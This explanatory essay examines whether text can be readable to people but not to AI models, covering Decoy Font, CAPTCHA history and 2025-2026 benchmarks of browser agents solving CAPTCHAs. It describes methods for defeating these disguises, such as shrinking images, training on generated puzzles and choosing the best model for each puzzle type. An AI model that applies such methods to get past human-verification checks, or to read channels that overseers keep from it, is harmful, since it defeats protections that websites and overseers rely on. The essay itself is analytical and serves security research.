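# Can any channel stay readable to people but opaque to capable language models?

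## What would a human-only channel be?

Decoy Font, a typeface that the design company Mixfont released in July 2026, draws two letters in every position. In one Mixfont sample, thin, sharp outlines spell SORRY ROBOT, and soft grey shading behind them spells HAPPY HUMAN. People can read both phrases by squinting or moving back from the screen, according to Dezeen's *Decoy Font protects messages from being read by AI*, and the shading usually stands out more to them. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images as input, typically outputs only SORRY ROBOT.

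A human-only channel presents information in a form that people can read easily but AI models cannot read at all. The difficulty is meeting both conditions at once, since ordinary print meets the first and random noise meets the second. For more than two decades, websites have tried to create such a channel with CAPTCHAs, which are automatically generated and graded tests meant to be easy for people and hard for software. More recently, writers have wanted one to keep their work out of training data, and people who oversee AI systems might want one to exchange notes that those systems cannot read.

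Shrinking a picture can defeat the kind of disguise Decoy Font uses. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, September 2026) tested 300 such pictures on ten people and six models. The people, who had no time limit, transcribed the soft text exactly in 96.3% of cases. None of the models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) got above 1%, even when the prompt explained that a second text lay in the shading and told the model to ignore the outlines. Shrinking the same pictures from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 wiped out the thin outlines, and the same six models then read the soft text in 93.7% to 100% of cases.

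### How a model takes in a picture or a video

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, so a picture must also be turned into tokens. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can classify images very well when it receives them as a sequence of small square patches. Current services use patches in a similar way. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, each patch is 28 by 28 pixels and becomes one token, so an image uses ⌈width/28⌉ × ⌈height/28⌉ tokens (the brackets mean "round up"). By that rule, a Decoy Font picture at 512 pixels square becomes 19 × 19 = 361 tokens, and the shrunken version only 9. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels for its recent models. Each token is a list of numbers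 that stands for its patch, and the model uses all of them, together with the words of the prompt, to work out what the picture shows. It can't step back from the screen for a different view, as a person can, unless some piece of software supplies one.

Services often resize a picture before cutting it up. Claude models from version 4.7 on receive at most 2,576 pixels on the long side. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a car 20 pixels wide in a drone photo of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels. The car reaches Claude about 6 pixels wide, while OpenAI's default setting rejects the photo. In Vohra and Xu's November 2026 study, cutting large photos into tiles raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 50.7% to 83.7% on 601 questions about small objects, because the tiles avoided those rejections. A model can therefore fail on a large picture because the service shrank or rejected it. Resizing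 does not explain the Decoy Font result, though, because those pictures are 512 pixels a side, well under the documented limits.

Video loses more before it reaches the model. By default, Google samples one frame per second for its Gemini models and turns each frame into 258 tokens, or 66 at low resolution. At that rate, the model receives ten of the 300 frames in a ten-second clip recorded at 30 frames per second. Anything visible only in fast movement can be lost between samples. Users can set a different rate, and several recent Gemini models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, also have an "agentic" mode in which the model chooses which parts of the video to load and how densely to sample them. Tech Dev Notes (2026) dates the documentation of that mode to 1 September 2026, so older tests of moving text provide little evidence about it. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude uses only the first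 frame of an animated image.

### Unaided, tool-assisted and trained reading

Three kinds of reading by a model matter here. In unaided reading, the model answers from the image or video as given, without tools or special training. In tool-assisted reading, the model or the person running it first processes the input with software, for example by shrinking or blurring it. In trained reading, the model has already learned from examples of the disguise. The Decoy Font test compared the first two without changing the model.

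In *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues measured all three on one set of images in October 2026. They took 1,076 pictures, mostly profile photos, from a working content-moderation system. People had embedded web addresses, contact details and slogans in the coarse patterns of light and dark in these pictures. Human viewers could read them, but the reviewing model reported no text. The scores below are ANLS, which measures, from 0 to 100, how closely a transcription matches the true text.

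| Reader | What it received | ANLS |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra, Qwen3-VL-235B, Qwen3.5-9B | Original picture | 8.3 to 26.5 |
| Tool-assisted: the same five models | Picture shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels | 6.3 to 68.6 |
| Trained: Qwen3.5-9B after training on disguised text | Original picture | 88.6 |
| Six people | Original picture | 98.6 |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, has the best score both unaided and with tools, and the score after training also comes from this model. Its training set included only 3,489 synthetic images. Someone who tested only the unaided models would have concluded that the disguise works, even though the trained model could read most of the disguised content.

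A poor tool-assisted score in the middle row shows only that one tool failed with one model. Shrinking helped both Qwen models and Gemini a lot, but Claude Opus 5 dropped from 22.3 to 11.1 and GPT-6 Astra from 8.3 to 6.3. Someone else may soon find a better size or filter.

Tool-assisted reading also doesn't always need a person who knows the trick. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Google Adds “Agentic Vision” to Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Google gave Gemini 3 Flash the ability to write and run code on an image before answering. Its examples are serial numbers and distant text, for which a model should zoom in. For soft shading, a model should shrink the picture instead. The feature doesn't prevent this, but a model that has the tool might not try it.

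The claim "models cannot read this" therefore means little unless it specifies the level of reader. At the unaided level, it describes how a product behaves with its default settings on a particular date. A claim about trained reading is much stronger, because it must hold even after someone has collected examples and tried to train a model on them. A refusal supports neither claim. OpenAI's guide states that its system blocks the submission of CAPTCHAs for safety reasons, so a tester who gets no answer there has learned about the policy but not whether the model can read the image.

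Even without any progress in AI, a person can get around every disguise by reading the text and typing it out for the model. This will always work because the first requirement on a human-only channel is that people can read it easily. It is also cheap. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier measurements in which commercial services had people solve CAPTCHAs for roughly 0.5 to 2 US cents each, with 80% to 90% right on the first try. A human-only channel can therefore, at most, stop a model from reading without human help. That may be very useful for some purposes, such as slowing down a bot that wants a million accounts, but it is almost useless for keeping one document from a determined reader.

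### Three sources of opacity

Decoy Font relies on a gap in perception. The pixels contain everything needed to read the text, but the model does not read it as people do. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same kind of gap, using pictures made by splicing and overlaying characters. Such a gap depends on the particular model and how it is shown the picture, so a better model or a simple filter may close it.

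Other designs exploit a mismatch between stored and displayed text. DJR's *September’s Font of the Month* distinguishes characters, the abstract symbols a document encodes, from glyphs, the shapes a font draws for them. Normally the two agree, but a font could draw the stored letters QXJJK so that they look like HAPPY. A program that copies the text layer (the stored character codes) gets QXJJK, while a person looking at the screen sees HAPPY. Any model that works from a screenshot also sees HAPPY, and it needs no special skill because the displayed letters are ordinary.

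The mismatch also excludes some people. Screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users, work from the stored text. Nicholas Doty raised this in 2015 on a mailing list of the W3C, the web's standards body. He was replying to someone who had built a font service of this kind, and he said that nobody with limited vision who relied on a screen reader could read the result. A puzzle or font that depends on sight meets the first requirement only for people who can see it, which is a real drawback in any channel meant for humans.

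The remaining source is a secret that the reader lacks, such as a password or a decryption key. A locked file is opaque to a model for the same reason it is opaque to a stranger, and better vision helps neither of them. This gives a channel for key-holders, which can include models, and it shuts out people who lack the key. Eric Lu, Mixfont's founder, wanted to find out whether typography could stand in for passwords or encryption, according to Creative Bloq's *This optical illusion font was created to baffle AI*. But Decoy Font contains no such secret, because its method is public and anyone can read the message by shrinking the picture.

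### Live challenges, published text and repeated tries

A CAPTCHA is a live challenge. A server produces it on the spot, grades the answer, lets it expire and can switch to another design when attackers catch up. In *CAPTCHAs*, a 2010 survey, Baecher, Fischlin and colleagues note that reCAPTCHA, then the best-known service, had no definitive version and that it began inverting the colours in part of each image soon after a researcher published an attack in December 2009. They advise treating reports of a break with caution, because each can refer only to one point in time.

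Published text is harder to protect than a live challenge, which only has to defeat the solvers that exist while its answer is valid. The text has to stay unreadable to every later model for as long as its contents matter. Someone whose model can't read a message posted in Decoy Font in July 2026 can keep the file and try again with next year's model. Lu himself told Dezeen that models might read the font easily within a few months. A transcript by one person is also enough to remove the protection for everybody.

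On the other hand, a live challenge usually gives the attacker more than one try. Baecher and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb from reCAPTCHA's developers, who wanted a CAPTCHA to count as broken once software solves more than 5% of the puzzles. That sounds strict until one counts the attempts. Let p be the pass rate, the share of challenges that a solver gets right on the first attempt. The chance of failing once is 1 − p, and the chance of failing n independent tries in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of passing at least once is therefore

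1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a bot solves the puzzle 5% of the time (p = 0.05) and can try 50 times (n = 50), its chance of getting in is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the website allows only three tries, the chance drops to 14%, so the cap on attempts can matter as much as the puzzle.

The formula holds only if the tries are independent. Wang and colleagues use it for their own estimates, assuming a fresh puzzle of the same type each time and a fixed prompt. Sending one Decoy Font picture fifty times to a model that sees only the outlines may produce SORRY ROBOT fifty times. A solver that learns from its rejections could do better than the formula predicts. Small samples can also mislead. With a plain request to transcribe the text, all six models in the September 2026 test scored zero on the soft text, but zero out of 300 is compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 1%. At 1%, fifty independent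 tries would succeed at least once about 39% of the time.

Reading a long document is a different problem from reading a short code, because a partly correct reading can still be useful. A model that gets 90% of characters right may be good enough for someone collecting training data, and certainly is for a person who wants the gist of a letter. With the same accuracy, and if the errors are independent, the model would read a five-character code correctly only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and a code with one wrong character is useless.

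The choice of score can hide this. When İncidelen and colleagues told Gemini 3.6 Flash about the second text, it transcribed only 0.7% of the soft phrases exactly, yet its answers averaged 0.32 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Some of the models' answers had a few correct letters and plausible guesses for the rest, but most bore no relation to the real phrase. How accurate a reading must be also depends on its purpose. A model that scores 68.6 on the moderation pictures may well notice that a profile photo carries an advertisement, which is enough to send the photo to a human reviewer, and still misread the web address, so that its reading can't be used to block the site.

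## How were the first CAPTCHAs broken?

In 1996 the computer scientist Moni Naor, in *Verification of a human in the loop*, proposed that a website should check for a person by setting a problem that people find easy and the best known programs often get wrong. According to Yampolskiy (2012), in *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs*, Naor also required that a computer be able to generate many such problems with their answers, and that programs fail often even if the people who wrote them knew exactly how the problems were generated. The search engine AltaVista built the first working system, to stop bots from submitting web pages to it. The system showed slightly distorted letters, which were meant only to defeat off-the-shelf OCR (optical character recognition, software that turns an image of text into characters).

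### The 2003 definition

In 2003, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, in *CAPTCHA*, gave the idea a formal definition. A solver's success is the probability that the test accepts it. A test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it meets two conditions:

- at least a fraction α of people have success greater than β;
- anyone who had a program with success greater than η could use it to solve a hard AI problem.

An AI problem here is a set of questions with correct answers and a rule for drawing questions at random. It counts as hard if no current program reaches a given accuracy within a given time and AI researchers agree that such a program would be difficult to find. With α = 0.9, β = 0.8 and η = 0.0001, for example, nine people in ten would pass more than 80% of the time, and a program that passed more than once in 10,000 tries could be used to solve the hard problem. The definition therefore depends on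 what researchers believe in a particular year. The authors thought no firmer definition was possible, because they regarded the human brain as a program that passes.

One of their designs shows how the second condition can work. The test shows a picture next to a distorted picture and asks whether the two have the same original. A correct "no" leads to another pair, and a correct "yes" passes. Suppose that someone has a program that passes with probability η. To undo the distortion in a new picture, they can pair it with each of the N originals in the collection, run the program on every pair, and pick at random among the originals that it accepts. This finds the right one with probability at least

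η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)).

With 1,000 originals, a program that passes 99.9% of the time would find the right one at least 33% of the time. For a program that passes 90% of the time, the guarantee drops to 0.45%, not much better than the 0.1% chance of a blind guess, so the proof is useful only for nearly perfect solvers. With distorted words, reading the words is itself the hard problem, so a program that passes has solved it, though only for that style of distortion.

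Von Ahn and colleagues also required that the code be public. An attacker may know everything about the test except the random choices behind each puzzle. For example, they excluded a test that asks whether a paragraph makes sense and takes its sensible paragraphs from a secret book, because someone who got hold of the book could pass without any progress in AI.

From this they argued that a CAPTCHA is worthwhile whether or not anyone breaks it, because either websites can tell people from programs or someone has solved a useful AI problem.

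The authors also proposed repeating tests that programs sometimes pass. If people pass 90% of the time and a program 10%, requiring at least two passes out of three lets in 97.2% of people and 2.8% of program runs. The number of rounds needed grows with 1/(β − η)², where β is the pass rate for people and η the rate for the program, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the rounds. Repetition doesn't help once programs do as well as people.

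### Distorted words

Yahoo used a CAPTCHA called EZ-Gimpy to stop bots from opening thousands of free email accounts a minute. It showed one warped English word on a cluttered background. The full version, Gimpy, overlaid words in pairs and asked for any three of the words. According to *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?*, Yahoo's Udi Manber was reluctant to use Gimpy without more testing because he feared it would put off real customers.

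Mori and Malik broke both EZ-Gimpy and Gimpy in 2003, in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*. Their program picked points along the edges in an image and recorded roughly how far away and in which direction the other edge points lay. It then searched for stored letters or words with a similar pattern. One version found letters first and assembled them into words, and it got 158 of 191 EZ-Gimpy images right (83%). Another version matched whole words and got 176 right (92%). On Gimpy, the program named three correct words in 8 of 24 images (33%). With so few images, the true rate could be between about 18% and 53%, but even 18% is enough for a bot that can keep trying. The public code helped them a lot because it could generate as many practice images as they wanted.

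EZ-Gimpy used only 561 words, which made guessing easier. In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2004), Chellapilla and Simard broke six CAPTCHAs from working websites without using a dictionary. They divided the task into segmentation, which means finding where each character is, and recognition, which means identifying it. A program must find all the characters and identify every one to pass, so its overall success rate is the segmentation rate times the recognition rate raised to the number of characters. For the email service Mailblocks, that gives 0.888 × 0.959⁷ = 0.662.

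| CAPTCHA | Segmentation correct | Recognition, per character | Average length | Whole puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.23 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.9% |

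Chellapilla and Simard wanted software to pass less than once in 10,000 tries, but even the two strongest designs, Google's and Ticketmaster's, missed that target by a factor of almost 500. Those two were stronger because the program seldom separated their letters correctly. Google's letters often touched each other, and Ticketmaster drew lines across its letters. When the program did separate the letters correctly, it recognized them about as well as in the other designs.

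In all seven experiments in *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005), convolutional networks recognized single distorted or cluttered characters as well as people or better. These neural networks apply the same small filters all over an image. The researchers trained them on 90,000 characters for each kind of distortion or clutter and compared them with 44 employees of a large software company. Neither the people nor the networks had to find the character first. When the researchers added fine ripples to the letters, people read them very accurately up to a strength of 40 and poorly from 60 on, while the network still got more than 96% right at 80.

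This result meant that designers could not fix CAPTCHAs by adding more distortion. Von Ahn and colleagues had pointed out that a cryptographer who worries about a 1,024-bit key can move to 2,048 bits, but they knew of no similar way to make AI problems harder. Designers could make the ripples stronger here, but that stopped people from reading the text before it stopped the network.

Segmentation, or separating the image into individual letters, was the remaining obstacle. Microsoft had already made its Hotmail CAPTCHA harder to segment by scattering arcs among the letters, and each arc looked like part of another letter.

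### Answers put to work as transcriptions

In *reCAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues estimated that people were solving more than 100 million CAPTCHAs a day by 2008. Their system used this effort to digitise old books and newspapers. Two OCR programs read each scanned page, and the system sent human readers any word that the programs read differently or that was missing from the dictionary. Each visitor saw two distorted words, the unknown word and a control word whose answer the system knew. If the visitor typed the control word correctly, their answer to the unknown word counted as one vote. Each OCR guess counted as half a vote. The system accepted a spelling with at least 2.5 votes, so two people who agreed with one of the OCR programs were enough.

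This method correctly transcribed 99.1% of 24,080 words from the *New York Times* archive, compared with 83.5% for standard OCR. In its first year, people solved 1.2 billion of these puzzles and transcribed 440 million words.

reCAPTCHA also made the either-way argument unusually concrete. Its control words were words that both OCR programs had misread, so a program that could solve the puzzles would improve OCR directly. The authors put the gain at 0.04p for a solver that passes a fraction p of the time, or about two percentage points for p = 0.5. But the design strained the rule against secrets, since it was safe only while attackers had no access to the stored answers.

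The older attacks failed on every reCAPTCHA puzzle that the team tried in 2008. Five years later, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached 99.8% on the hardest category. They worked at Google, which had bought reCAPTCHA in 2009, and had built their network to read house numbers for its maps. It had no separate segmentation step. From the whole image it estimated the length of the text and, for each position, the probability of every possible character. The probability of a complete answer was

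P(length) × P(first character) × P(second character) × …

This network didn't have to cut words into characters, so it avoided the wrong cuts that made earlier programs fail. It learned from millions of reCAPTCHA images and was tested on 100,000 others. An outsider would have struggled to collect that many examples in 2013, so the result doesn't show that ordinary spammers could do the same. But distorted text had failed by the 2003 standard, which assumes that the attacker has the generator and can make as many examples as needed.

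Google drew the same conclusion. Shet (2014) announced in *Are you a robot?* that distorted text alone was no longer dependable. Most visitors would now click a checkbox while Google's software assessed their behaviour, and only those whose behaviour was doubtful would get a puzzle.

### Picture grids and spoken digits

The new puzzle asked people to pick out all the pictures that matched a clue, such as cats or turkeys. It relied on machines being unable to recognize what a photo shows, rather than unable to read. In *I Am Robot* (2016), Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis solved 70.78% of 2,235 live reCAPTCHA challenges of this kind, in about 19 seconds each. They sent the pictures to Clarifai, an existing service that describes images in keywords, and ran them through Google's own reverse image search, then chose the pictures whose keywords best fitted the clue. On 200 image puzzles from Facebook,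 Clarifai's keywords gave the right answer 83.5% of the time.

Weak design explains part of that score. reCAPTCHA often accepted an answer with one wrong picture. On 700 saved challenges, the program used Clarifai's keywords to pick exactly the right set 40.2% of the time. With Google's leniency and sharper copies of the pictures, it would have passed 61.2%. Ten clues accounted for more than 90% of challenges. Pictures also repeated, one in 92 of the 700 challenges, so the researchers labelled 3,000 by hand and had their program look for repeats. This is the secret book from the 2003 paper, and it helped them pass without any advance in AI. Google changed the system after the researchers reported their findings.

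The grids probably collected labels as well. Sivakorn and colleagues sometimes passed with two right pictures and two wrong ones. They inferred that Google may have mixed pictures it had already identified with others it was unsure about, as reCAPTCHA had done with words. Another version showed house numbers from Street View and used the answers to improve Google Maps.

Blind users can't solve a picture puzzle, so reCAPTCHA also offered a spoken one, on the assumption that only people can understand noisy speech. That assumption also proved wrong. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of reCAPTCHA v2, cites a system called unCaptcha that solved 85.15% of the audio challenges in an average of 5.42 seconds. An attacker can choose the easier version, so a website that offers both is only as safe as that one.

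In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) solved 100% of the picture-grid challenges using YOLO models, a family of neural networks that find and label objects in photos. Earlier attacks had solved 68% to 71%. The 100% is not a first-attempt pass rate, because reCAPTCHA can ask for several challenges before it lets anyone through, but the number of challenges their program needed did not differ significantly from the number people needed. They also found that reCAPTCHA v2 relied heavily on cookies and browsing history, so the puzzle was no longer its main way of telling people from programs.

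### People against published solvers

A CAPTCHA that software can pass might still be worth having if people pass it faster and more often. Searles and colleagues tested this in 2023 by comparing people's speed and accuracy with those of published solvers. For reCAPTCHA v2, *Dazed & Confused* compares its own measurements of people using a real online service with earlier figures for people and software.

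| | Checkbox | Picture grid |
|---|---|---|
| People, earlier figures | 3.1 to 4.9 seconds, 85% | 16 to 26 seconds, 81% |
| People, *Dazed & Confused* | 1.85 seconds, 80% | 10.4 seconds, 93% |
| Published solvers | 1.4 seconds, 100% | 17.5 seconds, 85% |

In the earlier figures, software was slightly more accurate than people on the picture grids and about as fast. In the newer measurements, people were both faster and more accurate than the software. Neither ranking is very reliable, because the software's results come from separate work on other sets of puzzles. On either set of figures, the gap had become far too small for a test meant to stop all but one attempt in 10,000.

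The checkbox figures don't measure what people or machines can perceive. A checkbox contains nothing to misread, so the people who failed probably did so because Google's software flagged their browser as suspicious. The perfect score for software matches the attack by Sivakorn and colleagues, who got through using nine-day-old tracking cookies.

### Would later designs fall the same way?

According to the either-way argument, breaking a CAPTCHA would advance AI. In the later cases, CAPTCHAs were mostly broken because AI had already improved elsewhere. Goodfellow and colleagues already had a network for reading house numbers, and the attacks on picture grids used image tools that others had built for ordinary purposes. This is a problem for any design based on a commercially valuable skill, because many people will be working on that skill whether or not they care about the test.

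The record is less informative about how quickly a new design would be broken. Before 2024, someone usually had to build a solver for each design. Chellapilla and Simard wrote new segmentation code for every website, and Goodfellow and colleagues needed millions of examples of a single style. A website could therefore gain some time by changing its puzzle, at least until general-purpose models could attempt unfamiliar puzzles without such preparation.

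This history is also skewed by selection, because researchers attack popular CAPTCHAs and publish their successes. Designs that nobody tried to break, or that resisted attacks that were never published, would be missing. The defeats are not independent evidence either, since most involve still images of words or common objects. They give good reason to doubt the next puzzle of that kind, but much less reason to doubt text that is visible only in motion, which a solver can't read without combining many frames.

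## Do current CAPTCHAs still stop AI models?

Some CAPTCHAs still stop AI models, but fewer do each year. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues) tested people and browser agents, which are models that view pages, click and type in a web browser, on 225 puzzles of 20 types. People solved 93.3%, and the best agent, OpenAI's o3 working through a program called Browser-Use, solved 40.0%. In September 2026, *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues) tested newer models on 4,000 new puzzles of the same 20 types. People solved 94.1%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 69.2%.

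Better models probably account for only part of that rise, because the two teams used different pictures and software. Browser-Use often has the model choose from a numbered list of the page's buttons and links, which works badly when the task is to click an exact point in a picture. Zhang and colleagues had their models click and drag at exact screen positions instead.

### What the benchmarks measured

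Two other groups tested models without a live browser. In *MCA-Bench* (June 2025), Wu, Xue and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, separately for each of 20 tasks, so their main result is for models trained on the tasks. In *COGNITION* (December 2025), Wang and colleagues tested off-the-shelf models on puzzles from the *Open CaptchaWorld* collection. They sent each picture and its instructions to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 (with and without extra reasoning), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B, and asked for a written answer such as a number or a pair of coordinates.

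| Benchmark | Puzzles | How the model answered | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open CaptchaWorld*, May 2025 | 225, of 20 types | In a browser, through Browser-Use | o3: 40.0% | 93.3% |
| *MCA-Bench*, June 2025 | 4,000, of 20 types | In a fixed format, after training on each type | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 64.3% | 85.5% |
| *COGNITION*, December 2025 | 378, of 18 types | In writing | GPT-5: 60.7% | 80% to 90%, from earlier studies of other puzzles |
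| *CaptchaArena*, September 2026 | 4,000, of 20 types | In a browser, at exact screen positions | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 69.2%; Qwen3.5-9B after training: 71.7% | 94.1% |

None of these averages reflects how often web users meet each type of puzzle. To correct for that, Wu, Hu and colleagues, in *MirrorCAPTCHA* (July 2026), identified the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 websites, sorted them into 18 types, and weighted each type by how often a simulated visitor following links at random would encounter it. Ovis2-Agent-CAPTCHA-8B, a small model they trained on synthetic puzzles, had an average weighted pass rate 9.4% higher than that of the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much newer general models were available by then, so this is better evidence for the value of training than for how well websites are protected. The choice of software mattered here too. Zhang and colleagues point out that every agent using Browser-Use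 scored zero on 6 of the 18 types.

### Recognition fell first

Wang and colleagues counted a puzzle type as broken if the models passed it more than 40% of the time on average. Eleven of their 18 types were broken, including picking out an animal, choosing all the photos of a given object and finding the path to a destination. Given three fresh puzzles, a solver with a 40% pass rate has a 78% chance of passing at least one, and a solver with a 60% pass rate has a 94% chance. With GPT-5, each success on the broken types cost less than 10 US cents. Careful prompting was hardly necessary, since rewriting the instructions for each type raised the average pass rate across all models only from 42.3% to 43.4%.

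The models stayed below 20% on average on six types:

- Place Dot: mark the end of a car's path.
- Click Order: click icons in the order shown.
- Rotation Match: turn an object until it faces a given direction.
- Pick Area: click the largest outlined region.
- Patch Select: select every square of a grid that contains a given object.
- Dice Count: add up all the dice in a picture.

Each success with GPT-5 cost roughly ten to a hundred times as much on these types as on the broken ones. A bot operator would do better to pay human solvers, who charge a cent or two.

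*MCA-Bench* found a similar division after training Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The trained model read 98.5% of distorted words correctly, compared with 84.0% for people, and scored 96.0% at choosing squares from a three-by-three grid, compared with 88.0% for people. But it solved only 1.5% of jigsaw puzzles that required swapping pieces, while people solved 80.5%. On sliding blocks, it scored 36.0% and people scored 74.0%.

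Wang and colleagues recommended five of their six hard types as better candidates for long-term use. They left out Rotation Match because GPT-5's score on it rose from 0% to 50% after the model saw two worked examples. Less than a year later, models could largely solve two of the recommended five as well. The table gives the *CaptchaArena* results for all six types and for Slide Puzzle, in which the user moves a slider to the right position.

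| Puzzle type | Best of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3.5-9B after training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place Dot | 88.5% (GPT-5.4) | 20.1% | 100.0% |
| Click Order | 81.5% (GPT-5.4) | 90.1% | 97.5% |
| Rotation Match | 70.0% (Gemini) | 94.5% | 100.0% |
| Slide Puzzle | 40.0% (Gemini) | 43.9% | 99.5% |
| Pick Area | 37.5% (GPT-5.4 and Gemini) | 60.6% | 97.5% |
| Dice Count | 22.5% (Gemini) | 7.3% | 83.0% |
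| Patch Select | 12.5% (Gemini) | 10.4% | 73.5% |

Zhang and colleagues made new pictures for these types, so some of their puzzles may be easier than those in *COGNITION*. But the new pictures alone are unlikely to explain the rise from below 20% to 88.5% on Place Dot.

Dice Count and Patch Select were best at stopping AI models, but they are also hard for people. A website that used Patch Select would reject about one human attempt in four. People almost always pass Pick Area and Slide Puzzle, but an earlier version of the trained model passed 93.0% and 91.0% of them, respectively, when it had five tries at each puzzle. These two therefore protect a website only if it allows very few attempts.

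Extra tries don't always help this much. In *MCA-Bench*, the trained model solved 32.0% of classic character puzzles on the first try and 33.0% within five. If the tries had been independent, it would have solved about 85% within five, so an attacker probably gains far more from a fresh puzzle than from retrying the old one.

Averages for single models also understate the threat, because an attacker can use a different model for each type of CAPTCHA. On Bingo, where the solver swaps two grid cells to complete a line, GPT-5.4 passed 20.0% and Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 93.5%. On Place Dot, GPT-5.4 was far ahead of Gemini. Using the best model for each of the 20 types in *CaptchaArena* gives an average of about 80%, compared with 94.1% for people.

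### Puzzles designed to defeat agents

Several members of the *Open CaptchaWorld* team have since tried to restore the gap between people and models. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), Liu, Luo and colleagues first showed that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025, passed 100% of the older puzzles that ask for a particular animal and 80% to 90% of the older Bingo puzzles. Liu and colleagues think such puzzles are easy for agents because they break down into a few small steps, and the agent can check each step before moving on.

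They therefore designed 27 new types that depend more on judging a scene, remembering what has happened and carrying out the right action. Some ask the user to count the holes in shapes, drag jigsaw pieces into place or click red dots as they appear. Ten of the types use moving pictures. People passed 98.8% of the new puzzles, and the models did very badly:

| Model | Pass rate | Puzzles attempted |
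|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9% | 135 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.2% | 519 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.0% | 135 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.3% | 519 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 1.3% | 519 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0.9% | 519 |

GPT-5.2 solved eight puzzles (5.9%) at a total cost of $3,122, or about $390 per solved puzzle. Liu and colleagues also report that Gemini 3 Flash had the second-best score for a total of $6.50, which is well under $2 per solved puzzle. This weakens their argument that costs like GPT-5.2's would ruin an attacker with any budget, since a sensible attacker would start with the cheaper model.

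The gap between people and models also comes partly from how the puzzles were selected. Before the main test, Liu and colleagues made 20 pilot puzzles of each candidate type. They kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash passed fewer than 30% of these puzzles and people passed more than 90% of a sample of ten. The result shows that designers can find puzzles that the models of late 2025 fail, which is useful to a website, but it doesn't show how those models would do on new puzzles in general.

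This selection effect doesn't fully explain the low scores. The filter would have let through types with pass rates of up to 29%, yet most scores were far lower, and five of the six models in the main test weren't used to choose the puzzles. Those models did share a handicap in Browser-Use, the software they all worked through. On one jigsaw puzzle, for example, the agent clicked Submit at its sixth step without ever dragging a piece. But changing the software made no clear difference. Claude Opus 4.5 solved four of 135 puzzles through Browser-Use in the main test, two in a separate comparison, and six through Anthropic's Claude Cowork.

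The 98.8% human score also needs correcting, because it comes from people with a computing background. Eight people without one passed 85.2% of the puzzles. Two of them had only been to primary school, and the oldest, aged between 80 and 90, passed 66.7%. At the group's 85.2% rate, a website using these puzzles for the general public would reject about one human attempt in seven.

Liu and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro study the program code behind each puzzle type and write a hint on how to solve it. Gemini 3 Flash then attempted all 519 puzzles with the hints. This setup is close to what the 2003 rule requires, which is that a CAPTCHA's code be public. The overall pass rate rose from 3.2% to 6.4%, almost entirely because the pass rate on the red-dot puzzles rose from 15% to 100%. Most other types stayed at or near zero.

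One weak type of puzzle could still undermine the rest. If a website picks a type at random and lets visitors ask for another puzzle, an attacker can keep asking until the red-dot puzzle comes up, which would take 27 requests on average. The website could drop the weak type, but it would need to test its puzzles regularly against new models to identify it.

Hints are also a much weaker attack than training. The programs behind 25 of the 27 types can generate as many practice puzzles as an attacker wants, as EZ-Gimpy's code could. In *CaptchaArena*, training raised Qwen3.5-9B from 11.4% to 71.7%, and it had already reached 70.5% after training on only 600 puzzles of each type. The 5.9% pass rate for untrained models is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

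Other designers have looked for similar gaps in perception and reasoning. IllusionCAPTCHA, which Ding and colleagues published in 2025, uses visual illusions, and Wang and colleagues report that it held leading models near random guessing. But if the puzzle is multiple choice with, for example, four options, a bot that guesses still gets through a quarter of the time, which is 2,500 times the rate that Chellapilla and Simard were willing to accept.

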